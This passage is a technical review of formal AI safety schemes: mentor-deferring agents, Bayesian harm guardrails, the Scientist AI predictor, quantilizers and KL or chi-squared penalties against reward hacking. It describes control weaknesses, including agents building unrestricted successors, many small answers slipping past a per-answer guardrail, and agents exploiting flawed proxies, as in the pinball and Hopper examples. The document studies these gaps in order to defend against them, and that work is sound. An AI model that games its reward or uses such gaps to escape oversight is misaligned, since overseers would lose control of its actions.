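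The convergence can be slow. In the theorem, the chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If γ is 0.99, mentors would be in charge about 70 percent of the time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion. The agent also hands over control for safety, but the expected number of these handovers is finite however long it runs.

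### Stopping complexity and the safety proof

The safety theorem depends on the present moment's stopping complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment. If an alarm has just rung for the first time, the program can be "halt at the first alarm". In the middle of a long routine, the shortest program may be "halt at step 48,213,907", which takes more bits. Low stopping complexity therefore suggests that something new has happened, but not reliably, because "halt at step one million" is also short and nothing new need happen at that step.

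Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether an event E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these programs combine a normal model of the world with a "watcher" that reads the history. When the watcher halts, the reward becomes −L forever.
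2. If a watcher halts for the first time exactly now, its program has predicted everything so far as well as the normal model inside it. The evidence can't have counted against it.
3. A watcher of k bits has a weight of about 2^(−k). If the stopping complexity is k, the probability of −L forever is therefore at least 2^(−k), multiplied by a constant.
4. The best alternative is a reward of 1 forever. If p is the probability of −L forever, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower when L is large enough.
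5. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. An action that triggers a simple new event has a value of −1 or lower. The agent either has a better action or has already handed control to a mentor.

If the constant in step 3 is 2^(−10), for example, a ten-bit watcher gives a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. An L of 2^21, about two million, is then enough to force a handover.

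The protection weakens as an event recurs. The optimizing policy can trigger the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L ÷ 2^(K(E) + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, then E must already have occurred at least 36 times.

There is a tradeoff between safety and performance, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the required L. The bound on the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until this term falls below T. Even if L is only 2^20, that takes about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. The agent might do far better than the bound, but the theorem can't show that an agent with a large L would become competent within a realistic time.

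### Does this caution require a credal set?

Both proofs rely on a model that past evidence can't rule out, in which something new leads to disaster. They differ in how this model influences the agent's choice.

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Maxmin over the most probable models | Expected value under one prior |
| Why novelty looks bad | A doom model is in the plausible set | A small probability of −L outweighs any gain |
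| What sets the caution | β | L |
| Performance guarantee | Matches one mentor in the limit | Matches the best mentor, with a rate |
| Safety guarantee | Holds with high probability | Holds for every event that is simple enough for L |

An agent can therefore be comparably cautious without a credal set. The newer agent is also simpler, and its safety bound doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. Even the 2020 agent assigns a precise probability to every model and uses these probabilities to decide which models to consider. Its proof supports a worst-case decision rule, but gives no reason for an agent to lack precise probabilities for its models.

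The drawback of using a single prior is fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss decides what the agent does. The Golden Handcuffs design uses this to make its agent avoid novelty, and the mentor takes over when the aversion becomes strong enough. Without a mentor, a similar aversion could trap an agent in any behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", due to Jan Leike and Hutter, that makes AIXI almost certain it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI may then never learn to act well.

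Wyeth and Hutter show that a single prior can be treated as a credal set. They interpret the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as ignorance, so AIXI's beliefs represent every complete distribution that assigns the missing probability in some way. Their method of calculating expected utility gives the lowest expected utility over this set, so an agent that maximizes this value follows the maxmin rule.

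If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result is AIXI's usual value function, because the worst continuation of a history that breaks off is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. An ordinary AIXI agent with such rewards can therefore be seen either as trying to avoid death or as assuming the worst about what it can't predict.

With other rewards, the two readings lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance each time of ending the interaction. The first reward counts for half its value, the next for a quarter, and so on, so always acting safely is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth two thirds, which is less than acting safely. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the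 worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, and always taking the risk is worth four thirds. The maxmin agent then takes the risk, because assuming the worst makes an agent cautious only if it considers a bad enough outcome possible.

A variant of the Golden Handcuffs agent supplies this. Its models contain only rewards between 0 and 1, and it counts every missing reward as −L. Ebtekar and Cohen note that this is a case of Wyeth and Hutter's calculation, so the variant could equally be described as a maxmin agent. Wyeth and Hutter themselves say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism about it. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

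### Obstacles to building such agents

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers all computable environments. Cohen and Hutter's method can limit the agent to events that a program can recognize quickly, but the resulting agent is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate the agent, since some research suggests that they are also biased toward simple explanations. The theorems might not hold for an approximation.

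Both agents also treat good and bad novelty alike. If a simple test can detect that the agent has just cured a disease that no mentor could cure, a large enough L prevents the agent from being the first to do it. More adventurous mentors would make the agent more capable, but someone would have to establish that those mentors were safe.

The mentor needs to know a safe action when the agent hands over, but doesn't need to recognize every catastrophe. Knowing a safe action may still be difficult, because each mentor takes over in a situation that other policies have created. Mentors can also be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and abstains when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent can learn safely if enough of its inputs are close to what it knows, but it has no safe way to explore if all of them are far away.

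Finally, Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took control of the original might then be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem should rule this out if no mentor has ever built such a successor and a short program can recognize the act of building one. But the agent might be able to build one through steps that each have a precedent, and a program that recognizes the whole sequence might be too long for the chosen L.

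## Proofs that bound harm by the most cautious plausible theory

A system that reasons about worst cases can check the actions another AI proposes and reject the dangerous ones, instead of choosing actions itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, called a guardrail, and proves bounds on the danger it can miss. Yoshua Bengio had outlined the idea in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* in February 2024. Michael Cohen also co-wrote both proofs about agents that defer to mentors.

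The guardrail uses a predictor that keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if its own estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold.

The theories are used together to judge a proposed action. For example, an AI agent running a chemical plant might propose to open a valve, where the possible harm is a toxic leak.

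| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a leak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.06 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

The committee's average risk estimate is 11.6 percent. A cautious guardrail instead uses a plausible theory that predicts high risk. One version uses the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated risk, which is B, so its estimate is 20 percent. Another uses the highest estimate among sufficiently probable theories, which is 50 percent if C qualifies. With a threshold of 15 percent, a guardrail that averages would allow the agent to open the valve, while both cautious versions would stop it.

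As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the theories have precise probabilities, and only the decision rule is averse to ambiguity.

### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem covers the version that uses the largest product. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated tosses of a coin, and that the true theory is on a countable list of distinct theories and has a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, there is almost surely a time after which the guardrail's estimate is never below the true chance of harm.

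This is because the true theory's probability approaches 1 as data accumulate, so it eventually exceeds every rival's. After that, a rival can have the largest product of probability and predicted chance of harm only if it predicts a higher chance of harm than the true theory does. Any error in the rival's estimate is therefore on the side of caution.

Before that time the guardrail can be badly wrong. If theory C is true in the chemical plant, the guardrail's estimate of the risk is 20 percent when the real risk is 50 percent. The theorem doesn't establish how long this period lasts.

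The proofs require the true theory to have positive prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore follow a random walk, and the predictor keeps switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other, however much data it collects.

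### The bounds for dependent data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one. But if designers allow a failure rate of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this lower bound is 0.0005.

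Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's probability. When the true theory is generating the data, this price doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Otherwise, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.

This floor leads to a weak bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is at all times no higher than the largest value, across all theories, of

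(current probability of the theory × chance of harm under it) ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory).

With the numbers above, the divisor is 0.0005. A theory that predicts certain harm and has a probability of one in a million contributes 0.002, which is small enough to be useful. If the theory's probability is 0.001, it contributes 2, and the bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1. This happens even though the theory is 99.9 percent likely to be false.

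Well-supported theories can also make the bound useless. Dividing by 0.0005 multiplies every product by 2,000, and the multiplier grows as the true theory's prior shrinks. Suppose the leading theory has a probability of 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at only 0.1 percent. It then contributes 1.8 to the bound. Its contribution would be below 1 percent only if it put the chance of harm below about 6 in a million.

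A stronger bound avoids this inflation. The predictor ranks its theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this set. When it does, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate in the set.

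With the same numbers, α has to be below 0.0005. If α is just under that limit, the one-in-a-million theory drops out of the set, and the leading theory's 0.1 percent counts as 0.1 percent. But the theory with a probability of 0.001 stays in, and if it predicts certain harm, the guardrail rejects the action. So even under the stronger bound, one improbable theory can block an action that nearly all the evidence favours. The stronger bound is also harder to approximate, because the predictor has to determine which theories belong in the set.

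Keeping improbable theories helps when the records of harm might be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system records it. While the records are accurate, the evidence can't separate these theories, just as it can't rule out a doom model in advance. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After successful tampering, the data would wrongly favour the theory about records.

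### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor treats each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory, and all the theories start out equally probable.

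The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit of about 4.1. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes at various rejection thresholds.

| Guardrail's estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| True chance of an explosion | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
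| Average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Highest in the set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost every action |
| Highest in the set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected anything |
| Highest in the set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the set with α near 0 |

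The set-up implies that the most cautious guardrail rejects many safe actions. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and α is low enough for the set to contain every theory before the first pull. For any arm, the set then includes a theory under which all its features yield reward, so the guardrail rejects every arm with three or more features, which is about 95 percent of arms. Roughly half of all arms have a true chance of exploding below 10 percent, and the guardrail rejects nine in ten of these. In 57 percent of episodes it rejects all ten arms, so the episode ends before the agent can learn anything.

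The guarantee requires this caution. Each theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a failure rate of 5 percent requires an α below about 0.00005, and at any α below about 0.001 the set initially contains every theory. With a larger α, the guardrail's estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But that good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

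A lenient threshold is unsafe even when the agent knows the risk exactly. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of an explosion on each of 25 pulls has a 93 percent chance of causing one.

The experiment gives little reason to prefer worst-case estimates to averages, since averaging also prevented every explosion at low thresholds. But the conditions favored averaging, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the predictor used as its prior. A real designer couldn't count on having such a good prior.

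### Is the true theory on the list?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the harm bound, objects that the guarantee disappears if the true theory isn't on the list. The proof gives no guarantee when the best theory on the list is only approximately right. Verifying that the list is adequate for an AI acting in the open world would mean verifying the AI's model of the world, which the critique describes as the original safety problem in another form.

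Bengio had suggested that the theories could be computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for each extra bit. The list would then include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. He also wants the AI to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss a dangerous possibility only if people had missed it too. He considers a missing theory the serious danger, because a theory that wrongly predicts disaster only makes the system more cautious than necessary.

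Such a list makes it easier to include the true theory but harder to give it much weight. If the shortest program for the true theory has 100 bits, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a failure rate of 5 percent, α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set will contain almost any theory that the data haven't conclusively refuted. Data gathered before deployment help, because the guarantee can start from the probabilities at deployment. The designers still won't know how probable the true theory has become, so they can't be sure that their α is low enough.

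Defining harm is another difficulty, because the theorems assume that every theory assigns it a probability. Bengio rejects having people label examples of harm, because an AI could fit the examples too narrowly. He would instead describe harm in ordinary language and have the AI consider every plausible interpretation. The AI would then be more cautious when the interpretations disagree. Doing this is still an open problem, and so is keeping the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

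A co-author agreed in the forum post introducing the work, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, that obtaining such a predictor is probably the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs". In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists excessive caution as the first open question. He is encouraged that a neural network could approach the correct Bayesian probabilities with more computing power, without more data.

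### The Scientist AI safety argument

The harm bound assumes that the predictor reports its probabilities honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper is about the Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director. The design centres on a "Predictor" that answers questions with probabilities and is meant to have no goals of its own.

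The Predictor's training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would reward it only for approaching the correct Bayesian probabilities given a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers therefore couldn't use reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, or choose between versions of the Predictor by how well their deployments went. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers.

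A guardrail would make the system withhold an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, raised the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.4. A threshold of 1 would therefore block only the first increase, although the second is larger in percentage points.

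The earlier guardrail searches for the most cautious plausible theory, but this one uses a single probability averaged over the theories, and its caution comes from the threshold. Even if the argument succeeds, it therefore doesn't support ambiguity aversion.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the designers accept, even with the guardrail. It groups possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far they are from the correct probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the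 probability is at most one in a million.

The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

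They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network's errors often have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot for slow manipulation that covered all 10,000 replies, R would be at least 1 in 1,000. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

The case for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate steering than in a system trained on real-world outcomes. But the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of deriving one from the training rules, and an accidental correlation could still be strong.

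### What the argument assumes and what remains untested

The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities rather than by what would really happen, so it doesn't require the true theory to be on the Predictor's list. It therefore gives no protection against a danger that those probabilities don't reflect. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument honest mistakes due to poor data, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Their separate argument that the Predictor will be accurate does assume that a correct model is available.

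They also assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor gave the ideal probabilities. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these increases add up. Together they would raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 2 percent, although each increase would be well below a threshold of 1. Withholding answers must also be safe, which might not be true if the Predictor were supervising a power grid.

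Training must also give enough weight to questions about harm, and nobody may choose the prior or the data to steer the results. Developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's estimates, but a stricter guardrail would still withhold useful answers more often.

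It is also uncertain whether the Predictor would report everything it had learned. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, Bengio says that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The 2026 paper more cautiously accepts that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes supplementing the Predictor's judgements with partly independent controls, which could catch some errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

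Most of the design is untested. The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished algorithm, and its assumption that the Predictor will understand factual questions as people intend them still needs experiments. LawZero could test the safety argument by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. If a million randomly sampled Predictors included no dangerous ones, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that the dangerous share is below about 3 in a million.

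## Proofs that quantilizers and KL penalties guard against a worst case

Designers can also restrict an agent without checking each action, by keeping it close to a base policy, a trusted or familiar way of acting. The base policy might be the range of things competent people do, or a language model trained only to imitate human text. A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's actions. A KL penalty lowers the agent's score the further it departs from the base policy. Each method is the best response to an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst true reward within certain limits, so both are forms of the maxmin rule applied to a set of possible rewards.

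### Deriving the quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. Suppose each action has a proxy score and does a non-negative amount of harm that the score leaves out. The designers know only that this harm averages at most k under the base policy. An adversary chooses how much harm each action does, within that limit.

Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, and π₀(a) for the probability under the base policy. The proof has three steps:

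1. The agent's expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of π(a)/π₀(a) × π₀(a) × cost(a). If M is the largest of the ratios π(a)/π₀(a), this sum can't exceed M × k.
2. The adversary can reach that limit by putting the whole cost on the action with the largest ratio. A cost of k/π₀(a) on that action averages k under the base policy and M × k under the agent's.
3. To keep the worst-case cost at or below k/q, the agent must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. The highest-scoring way to do this is to give the best action its full allowance of π₀(a)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These actions make up the top fraction q of the base policy, so the agent is a quantilizer.

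According to MIRI's *New paper*, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as the base policy, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes one time in a million happens at most one time in ten thousand, even if the designers don't know what the disaster is. But if the agent ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, the worst-case harm has no limit.

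Suppose an AI trades shares, and its base policy is the behaviour of human traders. They make ordinary trades 90 percent of the time (scoring 1) and clever trades 9.9 percent of the time (scoring 5), and they manipulate the market 0.1 percent of the time (scoring 100). The hidden cost of their behaviour averages at most 0.1.

| Strategy | Chance of manipulation | Average proxy score | Worst average hidden cost | Guaranteed score |
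|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 1% | 5.95 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 10% | 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Always manipulate | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The best guarantee comes from q = 0.1, but this result depends on the designers' estimate of k. An average cost of 0.1 limits the hidden cost of manipulation to 100, so if manipulation scored more than 105, always manipulating would give the best guarantee. If the designers have underestimated k, the calculation can lead them to choose the manipulation they want to prevent.

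### Limits of the quantilizer guarantee

The cap on probabilities weakens over a series of choices. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any one action, but over 20 choices it can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of choices, as when a series of individually harmless trades sets off a crash, but not if the hidden harms of each choice just add up. Quantilizing over complete plans would restore the cap, but the designers would then need a trustworthy base policy for such plans.

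Taylor's proof also assumes that the hidden part of the reward can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose the hidden effects average zero under the base policy, but the least profitable 90 percent of actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the most profitable 10 percent have a hidden harm of 900. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only the harmful actions, so it does 900 of hidden harm every time. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but harms are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or optimizing, depending on the numbers.

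In the online post *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers unlimited benefits and costs the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous AI, because its actions could have enormous consequences in either direction. Quantilizing is more plausible for a limited task in which doing slightly better than a person is enough. Carey also warns against maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy score and an imitation score, because an agent that does this tends to settle on one action, and the adversary can then put all of the hidden cost on that action.

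A quantilizer might also build a successor that doesn't quantilize. If people almost never build unrestricted optimizers, the cap makes a quantilizer unlikely to build one either. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. The paper also says that performance seems to improve as designers lower q, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

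Another objection is that quantilizing only limits search. An agent can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by sampling 100 actions from the base policy and taking the best. Picking one of 100 samples takes fewer than seven bits of information, so the quantilizer does roughly as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only a few bits. If restricting an AI's output is not a satisfactory way to control it, quantilizing may be no better.

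The comparison is fair for the proxy score, but it leaves out how much harm each agent may do. The best few-bit output might be an instruction that no person would give. If human behaviour leads to a given disaster one time in a million, the best of 100 samples from it leads to that disaster at most one time in ten thousand, the same limit as before. The objection does succeed if the base policy picks short computer programs at random, because nobody has reason to trust such a policy.

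Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, using recordings of people as the base policy. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Proxy | What the pure optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish |
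| Hopper, a one-legged robot | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. Imitating all the recordings was much harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only Video Pinball satisfied the assumptions of Taylor's proof, so the theory didn't predict where quantilizing would help most.

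### KL penalties as a game against an adversary

When developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning, they commonly use a KL penalty. The KL divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy π₀ is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An agent that copies the base policy has a divergence of zero. One that always takes an action that the base policy takes with 1 percent probability has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The agent maximizes expected reward minus KL/β, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty.

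Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is equivalent to a game. The agent picks a policy, and then an adversary subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward for each action. The adversary must keep the average of e^(β × Δr(a)) under the base policy at or below 1. Its worst choice is

Δr(a) = (1/β) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

This choice is within the limit, because e^(β × Δr(a)) then equals π(a)/π₀(a), which averages 1 under the base policy. It lowers the agent's average reward by KL/β, the same amount as the penalty. No permitted choice lowers it more, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

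Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the base policy takes each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy takes the better action 73 percent of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both rewards end up at 0.62 and the agent gains nothing by changing its policy.

If the adversary lowers some rewards, it has to raise others. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The agent is guaranteed an expected reward of at least its penalized score under every reward function the adversary could have chosen. A stronger penalty extends the guarantee to more reward functions but lowers the reward it guarantees.

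The trained agent uses a single reward function. Like Wyeth and Hutter's account of AIXI, this result shows that a familiar agent behaves as if it were averse to ambiguity, so designers can get this caution without giving the agent a set of rewards to consider. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also lets an adversary distort the agent's beliefs about the reward, which leads to learned pessimistic rewards.

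A KL penalty protects poorly against rare disasters. The limit on the adversary involves an exponential, so the adversary can subtract at most 13.8/β from the reward for a one-in-a-million action, even if the true harm would be far greater. Limiting the KL divergence directly has the same weakness. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, an agent with a limit of 1 nat can cause it 9.5 percent of the time. Even a limit of 0.01 nats allows 0.16 percent, 16 times as much as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that a KL bound implies a small chance of reward hacking when both the bound and the base policy's chance of hacking are small.

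### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A third adversary may choose any true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the best response. They rescale the rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

Any such true reward is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder. To do the most damage, it makes the remainder low wherever the agent goes much more often than the base policy does. The agent's worst-case reward is then

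ρ × P − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the agent's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average under the base policy of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio compares how often the two policies reach a situation and take a given action there. Squaring makes large ratios count heavily. P² comes off because the correlation already fixes the part of the agent's departure that follows the proxy.

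The three adversaries treat rare actions very differently.

| Adversary's choice | Limit on the adversary | Agent's worst-case loss | Loss if the agent always takes a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden cost | Averages at most k under the base policy | k × the largest ratio π/π₀ | 1,000,000 × k |
| A change to each reward | e^(β × Δr) averages at most 1 under the base policy | KL/β | 13.8/β |
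| A reward correlated with the proxy | Fixed correlation, average and spread | √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²) | Up to about 1,000 standard deviations |

The units differ, so the last column does not rank the methods directly. But if the action were 100 times rarer, the loss would grow 100-fold in the first row, by only a third in the second row, and about 10-fold in the third row.

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that also uses a chi-squared penalty but trusts a fixed proxy. They used five simulated environments:

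- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose:** the proxy is the expected cost of treating a patient, and the true reward measures blood-glucose control.
- **Tomato:** an agent waters tomatoes, but the proxy adds a bonus for being at the sprinkler.
- **Chatbot:** a language model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

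In the results below, the base policy scores zero on true reward, and the unit is its standard deviation.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

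The max-min method had the better worst case in every environment, as expected, since it was trained on that measure. ORPO earned more true reward in Traffic, Tomato and Chatbot, but it had the advantage of using the true reward to choose the strength of its penalty, which designers can't do when the true reward is unknown. Max-min's clearest success was in Pandemic, where it did better than the base policy and ORPO did worse. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better still, with a true reward of 3.7.

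The worst-case figures leave out actions that the base policy never takes, to which the adversary can assign arbitrarily low rewards. In Tomato, a more thoroughly trained version of ORPO had a worst case of −1.1, but it took such actions about three times as often as the max-min agent. If the worst of these actions had a reward below about −13,500, the max-min agent would do better than this version of ORPO.

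Designers also have to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. When Liu and colleagues evaluated agents in Traffic at ρ = 0.9, one trained with ρ = 0.3 had a worst case of −22, while one trained with ρ = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330. In theory, the second agent should have done at least as well, because it was trained for that test. Its training must have ended far from the best policy, so the theorem's guarantee for the ideal solution is weak evidence about what a neural network will learn.

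### Good novelty, bad novelty and heavy tails

A penalty on departures from the base policy applies to improvements as well as to hacks. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty strength could favour a good policy over both a safe but mediocre policy and a policy that exploits the proxy. It tested KL and chi-squared penalties with two kinds of agent in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength worked in any run. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked in every run for one kind of agent and in about half the runs for the other. In the remaining two worlds, usually no strength worked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that if the base policy is poor, staying close to it limits how good the agent can become.

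Errors in the proxy can also be too large for a KL penalty to control. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain useless answer 1 percent of the time, and the base policy gives it one time in a trillion. The KL divergence of the chatbot from the base policy is only 0.22 nats. If the proxy overrates the answer by a million points, the chatbot's average proxy score rises by 10,000 points.

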